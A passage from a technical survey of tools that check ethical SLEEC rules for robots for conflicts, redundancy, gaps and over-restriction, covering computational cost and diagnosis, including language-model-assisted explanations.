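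A conflict check would not report this problem, because the exception does not forbid anything. If the team deleted the redundant rule, it would lose the only sign that somebody had thought about stressed patients. A better fix would be to add the exception to the second rule as well. The two rules would then be identical, and the team could safely delete either one.

### Why conflicts come first

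A conflict can make a useful rule look redundant. Feng and colleagues give an example with lettered events, which works like this with invented names:

- **D1:** `when DoorbellRings then OpenDoor`
- **D2:** `when DoorbellRings then not OpenDoor within 10 minutes`
- **D3:** `when DoorbellRings then InformUser`

Under the Toronto convention, D1 requires the robot to open the door at once and D2 forbids it, so no trace in which the doorbell rings can obey both. To test D3, the tool looks for a trace that obeys D1 and D2 where the doorbell rings but the robot does not inform the user. None exists, so the tool reports D3 as redundant.

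Neither D1 nor D2 is redundant, because removing D1 would allow the robot to keep the door closed and removing D2 would allow it to open the door. The check therefore reports only D3, which is not part of the conflict. If the team deleted D3 and then repaired the conflict by removing D2, the robot would open the door without telling the user that anyone was there.

The York definition avoids this mistake because it applies only to pairs of rules that do not conflict with each other, and a conflict with a third rule cannot affect the comparison.

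Feng and colleagues recommend the following order for the Toronto checks:

1. vacuous conflicts
2. situational conflicts
3. insufficient and over-restrictive rule sets
4. redundant rules

The third step follows the conflict checks for a similar reason. If the doorbell can never ring without a breach, the tool cannot find a harmful sequence of events that starts with the doorbell, even one that the repaired rules would allow.

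The team checks for redundancy last, partly because it is the least serious fault and partly because any rules added to prevent a harm found in the third step can make older rules redundant. After any repair, the team runs the checks again, since the repair may have introduced a new fault.

### Reasons to keep a redundant rule

Feng and colleagues expect stakeholders to resolve every other kind of fault, but allow them to keep a redundant rule on purpose. Getir Yaman and colleagues also let their experts leave a redundant pair unchanged.

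One reason to keep a redundant rule is that it may have its own legal source, as when a data-protection rule repeats a social rule about privacy. If the law changes, the team needs to know which requirement came from it. Alternatively, the team could merge the two rules and record both sources with the merged rule.

Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a redundant rule may also show stakeholders what the other rules lead to. Rule r5 states that a dressed user will have open curtains within 30 minutes, which stakeholders would otherwise have to work out from r6 and r7. Rule r5 also protects that deadline against later changes. If somebody extended r7's limit to 40 minutes, r5 would still require the robot to open the curtains within 30.

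However, extra rules make it easier to change one rule and forget another. Suppose the team decides that the robot need not open the curtains at night, but adds that exception only to r5. Rules r6 and r7 would still require the robot to open them. In the Toronto group's case studies, stakeholders said they had not intended any of the redundancies, and Feng and colleagues warn that the redundancies could have led to inconsistencies later.

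A team can keep a redundant rule in its document but leave it out when checking the robot's design. Getir Yaman and colleagues did this with Rule1 for the drone, because any design that obeys Rule2 also obeys Rule1. If somebody later relaxes or removes Rule2, the team has to test again whether Rule1 is redundant.

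## Rule sets that allow too much or too little

A file with no rules would pass every check described so far because it has no conflicts or redundancies, yet the robot could open the curtains on an undressed user or ignore someone who had fallen. A file that forbade nearly everything the robot does could also pass, as long as no rule required any of it. Whether a rule set is missing something depends on what people want from the robot. The rules alone don't contain that information, so someone has to supply it by listing **concerns**, which are things that should never happen, and **purposes**, which are things that must stay possible.

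### One statement for both

Feng and colleagues express both with the kind of statement that describes a breach in their redundancy check:

`exists event and condition while response`

A trace satisfies the statement if, at some moment, the event happens, the condition is true, and the trace fulfils the response, with any time limit counted from that moment. With "while not", the trace must fail to fulfil the response. The author can leave out the condition or the "while" part. A trace can obey a rule whose event never happens, but it satisfies the statement only if its event happens. For example, a trace in which nobody falls obeys every rule about falls but does not satisfy a statement that begins with `exists UserFallen`.

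Let L(R) be the set of traces that obey the rule set R, and let L(c) and L(p) be the sets of traces that satisfy a concern *c* and a purpose *p*. Then:

- R is **insufficient** for *c* if L(R) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅, meaning that at least one trace obeys the rules and contains the harm.
- R is **over-restrictive** for *p* if L(R) ∩ L(p) = ∅, meaning that no trace obeys the rules and achieves the purpose.

For both concerns and purposes, LEGOS-SLEEC searches for a trace that satisfies the rules and the statement together. A trace found for a concern is an example of the harm, while one found for a purpose shows that the robot can achieve that purpose without breaking a rule.

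The wording of a statement does not show whether it describes a harm or a goal. In two examples, Feng and colleagues use the same statement, that a user who is not underdressed asks for open curtains. They treat it as a privacy concern in one and as desirable behaviour in the other, but it makes sense only as desirable behaviour.

The concern check also gives a stronger guarantee than the purpose check. A rule set passes the concern check only if no harmful trace satisfies it, so the robot cannot cause the harm while obeying the rules. It passes the purpose check if even one successful trace satisfies it, and that trace may depend on luck or on odd behaviour by the robot.

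Teams should enter their concerns one at a time. If they enter two as a single set, the definition requires one trace that contains both harms, so the tool would report nothing if the harms could happen only in separate traces.

### A robot that has to leave too soon

Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restrictiveness with two rules for a care robot:

- `when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 10 minutes`
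- `when SupportCalled then LeaveUser within 15 minutes`

The stakeholders also want the robot to be able to stay with a user for at least 30 minutes after a fall:

`exists UserFallen while not LeaveUser within 30 minutes`

If the user falls at minute 0, the robot must call support by minute 10 and leave within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave by minute 25, which makes the purpose impossible to achieve. The robot can obey both rules, so they do not conflict.

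A rule that forbids the robot to leave for 30 minutes after a fall would turn this into a conflict. But it would require the robot to stay after every fall, whereas the purpose requires only that staying is possible.

The obvious repair is to give the robot more time after the call. How much it needs depends on when it calls:

| Time limit for leaving after the call | Latest departure if it calls at minute 0 | Latest departure if it calls at minute 10 | Can it stay 30 minutes after the fall? |
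|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | minute 15 | minute 25 | no |
| 20 minutes | minute 20 | minute 30 | no |
| 21 minutes | minute 21 | minute 31 | only if it delays the call |
| 31 minutes | minute 31 | minute 41 | yes, whenever it calls |

(A limit of 20 minutes is not enough, because the purpose also excludes leaving at minute 30 itself.)

With a limit of 21 minutes, the rule set passes the check, but the robot can stay long enough only if it waits the full ten minutes before calling for help, which no stakeholder would want. A better purpose would count from the call: `exists SupportCalled while not LeaveUser within 30 minutes`. The rule set would then fail the check unless the limit was at least 31 minutes. Alternatively, the team could change the second rule so that the robot leaves after support arrives, however long that takes.

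### An exception that forbids nothing

The curtain rule, in the short form that Feng and colleagues use, shows the opposite fault:

`when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`

Its author presumably wanted to protect the user's privacy. A matching concern is that an undressed user asks for open curtains and the robot opens them:

`exists OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed while OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`

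The following trace satisfies the concern:

| Minute | Event | Is the user undressed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | OpenCurtainRequest | yes |
| 5 | OpenCurtain | yes |

It also obeys the rule. The exception cancels the robot's duty to open the curtains, but it does not forbid the robot to open them, so the rule set is insufficient. The fuller English version, which Assadi and Inverardi quote, does not have this gap, because it adds that the robot leaves the curtains closed if the user is undressed. In the SLEEC language, the author can add the missing prohibition to the exception:

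`unless underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`

Under the revised rule, a request from an undressed user starts a 30-minute ban, which covers the whole period in the concern. No trace can satisfy both the rule and the concern, so the rule prevents the concern. The robot can still open the curtains for a dressed user, which keeps that purpose possible.

A team might also write the broader concern `exists OpenCurtain and underDressed`, which covers any opening while the user is undressed. The revised rule does not prevent this, because the robot can still expose the user in three ways:

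- It opens the curtains when nobody has asked.
- The user asks while dressed and undresses at minute 5, and the robot opens the curtains at minute 10.
- The user asks while undressed, and the robot opens the curtains at minute 31, when the ban has ended.

The broader concern is hard to prevent with a rule, because a SLEEC rule takes effect only when its trigger event happens. Under the Toronto convention, `when OpenCurtain and underDressed then not OpenCurtain` would work, because opening the curtain while the user was undressed would trigger the rule and break it at the same instant. But the tool would report a vacuous conflict, since no permitted trace can trigger the rule, and the team would have to remember that the conflict was intentional. The rule would not help in the York tools, where a ban begins only after its trigger.

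A concern can also be too broad. In the third version of the curtain rule, the stakeholders decided that the robot should open the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed. Under either of the concerns above, that decision would be reported as a gap. To avoid this, the concern's condition would have to include `and not highlyDistressed`, just as the rule had to include the exception.

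### The unresponsive user

ALMI's fall rule bans emergency calls for four minutes if the user does not assent. Calinescu and colleagues point out that an unresponsive person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the call when the user may need it most. They classify the rule as over-restrictive because the robot's safety purpose requires it to call for help in that situation.

The check finds this fault only if the purpose is specific enough. To state it, the team needs a new measure, `userResponsive`, which Calinescu and colleagues introduce as part of the repair. Each purpose in the table begins with `exists HumanOnFloor` and ends with a call to emergency support:

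| Condition in the purpose | Deadline for the call | Is it possible under the original fall rule? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 minutes | yes, if the user assents |
| `not userResponsive` | 4 minutes | yes, if the user is unresponsive but assents |
| `not userResponsive and not humanAssents` | 4 minutes | no |
| `not userResponsive and not humanAssents` | 5 minutes | yes, if the robot calls when the ban ends |

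The second answer is absurd. The tool gives it because it treats the two measures as unrelated unless someone connects them. In their paper on language models, Feng and colleagues extended the rule language so that rule writers can state such connections. Here, stating that `not userResponsive` implies `not humanAssents` would change the answer in the second row to "no".

The last row matters because Calinescu and colleagues write that no feasible trace includes a call for an unresponsive user. With a four-minute ban, that is true only for the first four minutes. After that, the robot may call, although the fall rule doesn't require it to.

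The repair limits the ban to users who are responsive and do not assent, so the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. If the user does not reply, the ordinary duty applies, and the robot must call within four minutes.

They also shorten the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict with the smoke rule but weakens the protection for someone who is conscious and refuses help. If the stakeholders listed a call within four minutes of such a refusal as a concern, the original rule would prevent it, but after the revision the robot could call at minute 2 without breaking any rule.

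### From values to concerns and purposes

Some purposes come directly from the description of the system. The Normative Requirements Repository's *BSN (Body Sensor Network)* page, for example, gives the goal of a network of body sensors as detecting emergencies by continuously monitoring a patient's health. Its rule file declares the events `EmergencyConfirmed` and `CallAmbulance`, so one purpose might be `exists EmergencyConfirmed while CallAmbulance within 5 minutes`. (The five minutes are invented.)

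Silva Junior and colleagues derive statements more systematically, using a similar body sensor network. They begin with what the stakeholders value and record it as goals. A functional goal states what the system is for, an adaptation goal states how it should adjust to change, and a normative goal states which value it should respect. Each normative goal has a form with fixed entries. For the goal "Vital Signs Consent", these include:

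| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | healthcare and data-protection regulations, medical ethics |
| Class | ethical, legal, social |
| Principle | autonomy |
| Proxy | assent or consent |
| Definition | monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised |

The team then breaks the goals into tasks, such as informing the patient of the purpose and obtaining consent. Software translates both into the SLEEC language. A goal to *achieve* something becomes a "when … then" rule, and a goal to *maintain* something becomes an "exists … while" statement, which serves as a purpose. Each goal lists its source and principle, so the team can trace a faulty rule to the value behind it.

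However, the translation can lose part of a goal. "Vital Signs Consent" is a goal to achieve, and its template produces a rule about completing the consent task when the system meets the patient. The goal's definition also forbids the system from monitoring signs that the patient has not authorised, but the rule does not. A concern could cover this, for example `exists PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors and not patientConsentsFullTracking`. The network's ban on outdoor tracking would not prevent this concern because, as written, the ban lasts only for the instant when partial consent takes effect.

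Goals to "maintain" something have a different problem, because the word suggests ongoing action but an "exists" statement needs only one occurrence. A rule set could pass even if it allowed the system to check the patient once and never again. It would be safer to list the failure as a concern, for example that the system does not take a reading within five minutes of when it is due. The rules would then have to prevent every such failure.

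Exceptions in the rules are another source of concerns, because stakeholders usually add them in response to a worry. If they also record that worry as a concern, the tool can check whether the exception prevents it. This check would reveal that DAISY's exception for stressed patients has no effect because another rule still requires the examination.

### Lengthening the list

A rule set can be complete only relative to a list of concerns and purposes, so the checks cannot find a harm that nobody listed. Feng and colleagues found 38 insufficiencies across nine case studies, even with lists written by the stakeholders. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they want formal criteria for deciding when to stop adding rules.

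Laws and standards are one source of more entries. For ALMI, Calinescu and colleagues list sources including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the EU's AI Act and data-protection law, and guidance from British regulators such as the Care Quality Commission. Most of these are too general to copy into a rule file, so someone has to work out what would count as a breach by a particular robot. The robot may also lack the necessary capability. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding `RemoveData` to DAISY so that patients can have their data deleted. Until someone declares that event, no concern or purpose can be written about it.

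Incident records could be useful because accident reports, like traces, list events in order, often with times. A team could pick out the event and conditions that made the outcome harmful, write them as a concern, and test the rules of similar robots against it.

Calinescu and colleagues also recommend shared collections of requirements for particular kinds of system. The Normative Requirements Repository already publishes rule sets with the stakeholders' corrections marked. A team would have to match the names of the events and measures before it could reuse a concern from another robot's rule set.

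Language models could also suggest concerns. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest relations between events or between measures, it tended to suggest relations that did not exist, so the researchers filtered out contradictory suggestions before stakeholders reviewed the rest. If a model wrongly suggests that two events can never happen together and nobody notices, the tool will ignore every trace in which they do, and a real harm may look impossible. A mistaken concern is less risky, because at worst the tool reports a trace that stakeholders review and judge harmless.

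## How much computation the checks need

A team has to repeat the checks after every repair, so running time matters. Even rules without deadlines can in theory produce problems that no known program solves quickly. Rule sets are small in practice, though, and published running times range from 20 seconds to more than six hours.

### The worst case for rules without deadlines

Troquard and colleagues translated SLEEC rules into classical logic, leaving out time, and studied how much computation it takes to reason with the translation. A rule set *entails* an obligation if the obligation holds in every situation where all the rules hold. Deciding whether a rule set entails an obligation is coNP-complete, even if every condition and every response is a single variable or its negation.

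"CoNP" means that if the rules do not entail the obligation, there is evidence of this that can be checked quickly. The evidence is a list of true-or-false values under which every rule holds and the obligation does not. If the rules do entail the obligation, no such list exists, and a naive program would have to try every combination of values to confirm this, over a billion for 30 variables. "Complete" means that every other problem with this kind of evidence can be translated quickly into a question about SLEEC rules. A program that was fast on every rule set would therefore make all those problems fast to solve too, and nobody knows of such a program.

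The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or *c*", and the solver has to find values that make every clause true. Troquard and colleagues turn this clause into a SLEEC rule:

if not *a* then *c*, unless *b*, in which case nothing

Their compilation gives two lines:

- if not *a* and not *b*, then *c*
- if not *a* and *b*, then nothing

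The line that ends in "nothing" has no effect. The other line fails only when *a*, *b* and *c* are all false, which is also the only case where the clause is false. A puzzle with 100 clauses therefore becomes a set of 100 rules.

Suppose an obligation *x* appears in none of these rules. If the puzzle has a solution, all the rules can hold while *x* is false, so they do not entail *x*. If it has no solution, no situation satisfies all the rules, so in classical logic they entail everything, including *x*. A program that decides entailment can therefore decide whether a puzzle is unsolvable.

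Redundancy is equally hard to check in this setting, because a rule is redundant exactly when the other rules entail it. Suppose we add the rule "if *y* then *x*" to the puzzle's rules, where *x* and *y* are both new. The added rule is redundant only if the puzzle is unsolvable. Checking consistency is NP-complete, and one situation that satisfies all the rules is enough to prove them consistent.

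This difficulty also applies to the checks with deadlines. A trigger in the SLEEC language may contain any combination of "and", "or" and "not", so just finding out whether a rule's trigger is possible can require solving such a puzzle.

These worst-case results don't predict how long it takes to check a typical set of 30 rules. Troquard and colleagues point out that any off-the-shelf satisfiability solver can do the reasoning. They also see no reason to restrict rule writers to simple conditions, because the problem is already coNP-complete with single-variable conditions, and complex conditions don't move it into a harder class.

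### A form that is always easy

Troquard and colleagues also give a restricted form of the problem that a program can always solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the rule set. In this form, every condition must be a negated variable, such as "not *p*", and every response must be a variable without a negation.

Suppose a rule has the condition "not *p*", the response *o*, and an exception for "not *r*". It compiles to "if not *p* and *r*, then *o*". To test whether the rules entail *o*, a program sets *o* to false and looks for other variables that must then be false. For example, if *p* is already known to be false, this compiled rule forces *r* to be false too. Each step settles at least one more variable, so the process soon ends. If the resulting values violate a compiled rule, *o* cannot be false, so the rules entail it.

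Troquard and colleagues call such restrictions drastic, but this one is milder than it looks, because some rules can be made to fit by renaming their variables. The curtain rule applies when the user asks, is not dressed and is highly distressed, so only one of its conditions is negated. If the rule's author takes "the user has not asked" and "the user is calm" as the basic variables, all three conditions become negated, and the rule fits once its double response is split in two. Renaming fails if one rule has "dressed" as a condition and another has "not dressed". The axiom that the robot cannot be obliged both to open the curtains and to leave them closed also does not fit the form.

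### What the model checker needs

Getir Yaman and colleagues measured how long the York tool takes on the dressing robot's 21 rules and on three smaller sets drawn from them. The tool checks only the overlapping pairs:

| Rules | Possible pairs | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 12 |
| 15 | 105 | 32 |
| 21 | 210 | 49 |

They describe the growth in the last column as only slightly faster than linear, and expect other rule sets to behave similarly. That seems optimistic, because the number of rules rises about fourfold and the number of pairs nearly tenfold. They also picked the smaller sets to contain as many overlapping pairs as possible, which makes the growth look slower. Five rules chosen at random from the 21 would have between two and three overlapping pairs on average.

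They then multiplied all the deadlines by two, four and eight, so that a two-minute limit became four, eight and finally 16 minutes. The times below are the most that any of the four rule sets needed for conflicts and redundancies together, on a server with two terabytes of memory:

| Deadlines | Longest total time |
|---|---|
| as written | 38 minutes |
| doubled | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| four times as long | 5 hours 19 minutes |
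| eight times as long | unfinished after 6 hours |

The redundancy check on all 49 pairs was the only run that did not finish. In every set, checking for conflicts was two to 20 times faster than checking for redundancies. A conflict check explores a single process in which the two rules run together, whereas a redundancy check compares two processes.

The time needed to check for conflicts grew roughly in line with the number of pairs, while the time needed to check for redundancies grew exponentially. The number of pairs can't explain exponential growth, because the tool checks each pair separately. Getir Yaman and colleagues attribute the growth to pairs with more measures and deadlines, and most of these pairs appear only in the largest set. With deadlines eight times as long, both checks on the 15-rule set took at most 41 minutes. The six remaining rules added 17 pairs, which took more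 than five hours to check.

### Why longer deadlines cost so much

If nothing else changed, doubling a deadline would only double the number of states in a rule's process. Getir Yaman and colleagues attribute the extra growth to the measures, whose values can change at every tock.

The firefighting drone has one true-or-false measure, three wind speeds and 36 temperatures (0 to 35), which makes 2 × 3 × 36 = 216 combinations. There are 216 possible histories after one second, 46,656 after two and about ten million after three. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

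FDR can treat two of these histories as the same state if they end with the same values and the same time left on each deadline. If it had to keep all the histories apart, it could never finish checking a two-minute deadline. With shared states, a rough count for two rules with two-minute deadlines gives up to 121 × 121 × 216 states, or about 3.2 million. Doubling both deadlines roughly quadruples that number. The measured times fit this estimate fairly well, since they rose by a factor of 2.4 when the deadlines first doubled and 3.5 when they doubled again.

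Each new true-or-false measure doubles the number of combinations to check, so ten of them multiply it by about a thousand. Limiting a numeric measure to a few values reduces the number. With five well-chosen temperatures, the drone would have 30 combinations instead of 216.

Getir Yaman and colleagues propose a larger time unit, equal to the greatest common factor of all the time limits in a pair. For the dressing robot's limits of 120, 90 and 60 seconds, one tock could stand for 30 seconds, and the longest limit would need four tocks instead of 120. Their tools did not yet include this, and it would not help every pair. A two-second alarm deadline and a five-minute ban would still need 150 tocks. If someone changed the alarm deadline to seven seconds, the unit would go back to one second and the ban would need 300 tocks.

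The team can also exclude combinations of values that cannot occur, but someone has to specify which ones are impossible, and a mistake could hide a conflict. Running the pairs on separate computers is safer, although the whole check still takes as long as the slowest pair. After changing a rule to repair a problem, the team only needs to recheck the pairs that contain it, which for the dressing robot is about five of the 49 on average.

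### Whether FOL\* is decidable

LEGOS needs no extra records for long deadlines, but its search may never end because metric first-order temporal logic, the logic Feng and colleagues built it for, is undecidable.

FOL\* is undecidable too. Its records can describe the run of a computer program. Each record represents one step and holds the step number, the current instruction and the values of two counters, which are enough memory for any computation. A formula can require a first step and a correct next step after every step except "halt". Since a solution contains only finitely many records, the formula has a solution exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program halts.

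SLEEC rules use only a small part of this logic. They cannot compare a measure's values at different moments, so they cannot keep a counter. If all the time limits are fixed whole numbers, a checker needs to store only which limits are running, how long each has left and which conditions on the measures are true. That gives a finite number of states, so an exhaustive search could always finish checking such a rule set. LEGOS does not search this way, which is why it can run forever on rules like the night-watch robot's.

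A limit on the number of records prevents this and makes the problem decidable. Feng and colleagues limited the number of records rather than the length of time or the range of values because laws often refer to periods of several years. The search can still take a lot of computation. A direct method would need about *v*ᵏ copies of a statement, where *v* is the number of records and *k* is how deeply the phrases "for every" and "there is" are nested. With 50 records, that is 2,500 copies at depth two and over six million at depth four. LEGOS avoids most of this work by adding records and rules only as needed.

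Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS on 18 legal and business properties, each at four sizes. The second and third sizes allowed ten and 100 times as many records and wider ranges of values, and the fourth had no limits. Size made little difference to the running time unless the answer depended on it. When no solution existed, LEGOS proved this in under four seconds. Finding a solution took between 0.04 seconds and 32 minutes. The slowest case concerned a health-records system in which deleting data becomes more expensive over time, so the user has to build up enough credit first. Most of the 32 minutes went on making sure that the solution was the smallest possible. Without that requirement, LEGOS found one in 14 seconds.

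LEGOS can record proofs for unsatisfiable results. In tests on eight SLEEC rule sets, Feng and colleagues found that recording these proofs added 0.03 seconds on average.

### Comparing the two sets of timings

In the nine case studies that Feng and colleagues used to evaluate LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool took between 20 and 46 seconds to analyse a whole rule set, on a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory. (Their text gives 21 to 49 seconds.) The number of rules was a poor guide to the time, as these four cases show:

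| Case study | Rules | Defeaters | Measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPEN, a forest-protection system | 15 | 5 | 18 | 25.3 |
| Body sensor network | 29 | 4 | 31 | 46.0 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 42 | 20.3 |
| ALMI | 39 | 8 | 15 | 30.0 |

The dressing robot had the most defeaters and measures of the nine, but its check was the fastest. York's check of its own dressing-robot rules took 38 minutes, over 100 times as long, on a far more powerful computer.

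The Toronto approach is probably faster on rules like these, but the measured gap is a poor guide to how much faster. The groups used different rule sets, and Feng and colleagues decline to make a quantitative comparison because the two tools define the faults differently. FDR explores every state that a pair of rules can reach. LEGOS-SLEEC uses a shortcut for situational conflicts that misses the transitive ones, and a complete search for those might take much longer. But its times also include checks for insufficient and over-restrictive rule sets, which the York tool does not perform.

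York's longest times also come from a stress test with artificially long deadlines, and Toronto's nine case studies included no such test. A fairer comparison would run both tools on the same rules and the same computer, then lengthen the deadlines and the chains of events separately. Longer deadlines should hardly affect LEGOS, but longer chains probably would because each link adds records. The York tool would still examine only two rules at a time.

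Getir Yaman and colleagues consider their running times acceptable during development, and a team could leave a 38-minute check running overnight. Experts negotiating rules in a meeting need an answer before they move on to the next rule, so the difference between half a minute and half an hour matters a lot to them.

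## Explaining a conflict and deciding how to resolve it

Before a lawyer can discuss a repair with the other stakeholders, they need to know when the rules conflict and which words cause the problem, not just that a conflict exists. The York and Toronto tools produce different kinds of evidence, and both groups have worked on making it readable.

### What a counterexample leaves out

The York tools show a conflict as a trace that ends where nothing more can happen. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* gives an example with two rules for a care robot:

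- **R1:** `when DetectUserFallen then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes unless emergencyLevel > L4 then CallEmergencySupport`
- **R2:** `when DetectUserFallen and emergencyLevel < L2 then not CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`

The model checker returns this trace:

`DetectUserFallen, emergencyLevel.E1, emergencyLevel.E1, tock, ..., tock`

In the trace, the user falls, the emergency level is read for each rule, and two minutes pass. (E1 is presumably the level that the rules would call L1.) The trace omits the most important event, the call for support, because R2 prevents it. It also does not show which clause of each rule applies, so a reader has to work out that a minor emergency leaves R1's ordinary two-minute deadline in force and also triggers R2's ban.

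### From a proof to the clauses involved

LEGOS-SLEEC often has no trace to show. When it finds a vacuous conflict or a redundant rule, the result is that no suitable trace exists, so the explanation has to come from the proof. Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a redundancy, which makes a short proof. With invented names, the rules are:

- **r13:** `when UserFallen then CallSupport within 10 minutes`
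- **r14:** `when UserFallen and userAlone then CallSupport within 20 minutes`

A robot that obeys r13 also obeys r14, so r14 is redundant. To prove this, the tool assumes that the robot obeys r13 and breaks r14, and derives a contradiction:

| Step | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After every fall, a call comes within 10 minutes. | r13 |
| 2 | There is a fall with the user alone, and every call comes at least 20 minutes after it. | breach of r14 |
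| 3 | Let this fall happen at time *a*. Every call comes at *a* + 20 or later, and the user is alone. | step 2 |
| 4 | Some call comes between *a* and *a* + 10. | step 1, applied to the fall at *a* |
| 5 | Let this call happen at time *b*. Then *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *a* + 10. | step 4 |
| 6 | *b* ≥ *a* + 20, and the user is alone. | step 3, applied to the call at *b* |
| 7 | *b* ≥ *a* + 20. | first half of step 6 |
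| 8 | Contradiction. | steps 5 and 7 |

(Step 2 is slightly simplified because it ignores calls made before the fall. The published explanation also names r13 as the redundant rule, but the proof shows that it is r14.)

The tool then works backwards from the contradiction. Step 5 depends on r13's trigger, response and time limit, and step 7 depends on the same parts of r14. Neither depends on `userAlone`, which dropped out after step 6. The diagnosis shows the two rules and highlights only the parts that the proof needs:

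> Redundant rule: **when UserFallen** and userAlone **then CallSupport within 20 minutes**
>
> Because of: **when UserFallen then CallSupport within 10 minutes**

The highlighting narrows down where a repair could work. Replacing `userAlone` with another condition would leave r14 redundant, because the proof does not use `userAlone`. Extending r13's limit to 25 minutes would make r14 useful again. The highlighting leaves out rules that the proof does not use, so an author with fifty rules would see only these two. Feng and colleagues remove unnecessary steps from a proof before they trace it back, because those steps could cause irrelevant clauses to be highlighted.

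A proof gives one reason for a fault, and there may be others. If a third rule required a call within 15 minutes of every fall, r14 would still be redundant after the change to r13. The team would have to run the check again to find this out.

### Showing the situation as well

A situational conflict needs both kinds of evidence, because the rules clash only after certain events. Once LEGOS-SLEEC has found a situation with a blocked response, it adds that situation to the rules as facts and uses the proof of the resulting contradiction to highlight the clauses responsible. For ALMI's fall and smoke rules, the diagnosis would contain something like this:

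| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | minute 0: HumanOnFloor, humanAssents = false; minute 1: SmokeDetectorAlarm |
| Blocked response | CallEmergencySupport |
| Conflicting rule | **when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes** |
| Because of | when **HumanOnFloor** … unless **not humanAssents then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes** |

(The dots stand for the duty to call when the user assents, which plays no part in the conflict.)

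The first version of the tool also listed the value of every measure at each moment, although usually only two or three mattered. Kolyakov and colleagues changed it to show only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules' triggers and defeaters. For ALMI, this cut the list from 15 measures to three. When a rule set fails to prevent a listed harm, the new version also shows which existing rules mention the events involved, since one of them may need changing.

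A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tested the new diagnoses. Each person repaired problems in two case studies with the old version and in two others with the new one. All four were faster with the new version, taking on average about 40% less time to repair a situational conflict and half as much time to repair an insufficient rule set. Some of that gain came from a new editor that autocompletes the names of events and measures. Four people are also too few for a precise estimate. The list of related rules helped when it was short, but for ASPEN, the forest-protection system, it contained nine rules, and reading them was not much better than searching the whole file.

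A diagnosis of this kind identifies clauses, but stakeholders usually disagree about values. Linking rules to goals, as Silva Junior and colleagues do, can help. When their body sensor network's rules about consent and outdoor tracking conflicted, they could trace one rule to the goal of respecting the patient's latest consent and the other to the goal of monitoring vital signs. These goals give a lawyer and a doctor a better starting point for resolving the conflict than the rule numbers alone.

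### Explanations and repairs from a language model

SLEEC-LLM, which the York group presented in 2025, uses a large language model to put the model checker's counterexamples into ordinary language. The prompt contains the rules, their translation into CSP, the counterexample and a description of the robot. The language model fills in a form with the names of the two rules, a scenario in which they conflict, the type of error and a justification. It also suggests two repairs, each of which may add, combine, remove or modify rules.

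Two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology tried the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a rule set with four deliberate faults using SLEEC-LLM, and then another 25 minutes to repair a different rule set without it:

| Rule set | Language model | Faults repaired | Time | Submissions to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
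| ALMI | no | 2 of 4 | ran out | 6 |
| ASPEN | yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| ASPEN | no | 2 of 4 | ran out | 8 |

The average time per repair fell by 63%, from 12.5 minutes to under five. Participants liked the explanations, although some of the suggested rules had syntax errors. Both groups used the language model first, so practice should have helped them when they worked without it, but they may also have been tired by then. Each row has only one result, so a difference between the groups could account for part of the gap.

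A larger concern is that participants only had to produce a rule set that passed the checker, and deleting an important rule can achieve that. Running the checker again shows whether a suggestion leaves the conflict in place, but not whether it removes the conflict by giving up something the stakeholders wanted, so they still have to read each suggestion carefully.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for relations between events or measures, not for repairs. For example, one rule may require a robot to mute its notifications when its battery is low, while another requires it to send the user a warning at the same moment. The checker alone reports no conflict, but GPT-4 identified the two actions as incompatible.

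Across nine case studies, GPT-4 suggested 103 relations, and a majority of the stakeholders who reviewed them accepted 53. Adding those 53 exposed 13 new problems (six vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies), all of which the stakeholders considered relevant. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might well make fewer mistakes.

A relation can also appear in a diagnosis. Suppose a rule requires the triage system DAISY to examine a patient's state on meeting them, and a relation prevents the two events from happening at the same instant. Under the Toronto convention, the examination must happen at once, so the rule can never apply. The diagnosis shows the rule and the relation together, which suggests allowing ten minutes for the examination as a repair. People still have to write such repairs, because the Toronto group has left automatic suggestions for future work.

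### Conflicts that no robot could avoid

A diagnosis is more useful if it separates conflicts the robot could have avoided from those it could not. The York check does not make this distinction, but the one that Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026) present in *SLEECinFRET* does. They extended FRET, a NASA tool for managing the requirements of safety-critical systems, to accept SLEEC rules.

FRET tests whether requirements are *realisable*, which means that somebody could build a component that obeys them whatever its environment does. Take a robot in a nursing home with two requirements:

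- In freezing weather, the robot has no duty to open the window.
- If the user asks, the robot has a duty to open the window, unless the user is undressed, in which case it has a duty not to.

These requirements are consistent, since the robot can satisfy both on a warm day, but they are not realisable, because the robot controls neither the weather nor the user. FRET's counterexample is a request from a dressed user in freezing weather. Mirani and colleagues narrow the second requirement's trigger so that it applies only if the user asks and it is not freezing, and the requirements then pass FRET's check.

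But the repair also removes a privacy protection. Before it, if an undressed user asked for an open window in freezing weather, the robot had a duty not to open it. The repair switches off the whole requirement in freezing weather, including its privacy exception, so the robot has no duty either to open the window or to keep it closed. Extending the exception to "unless the user is undressed or it is freezing" would resolve the conflict and keep the protection.

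### Repairs for ALMI's two rules

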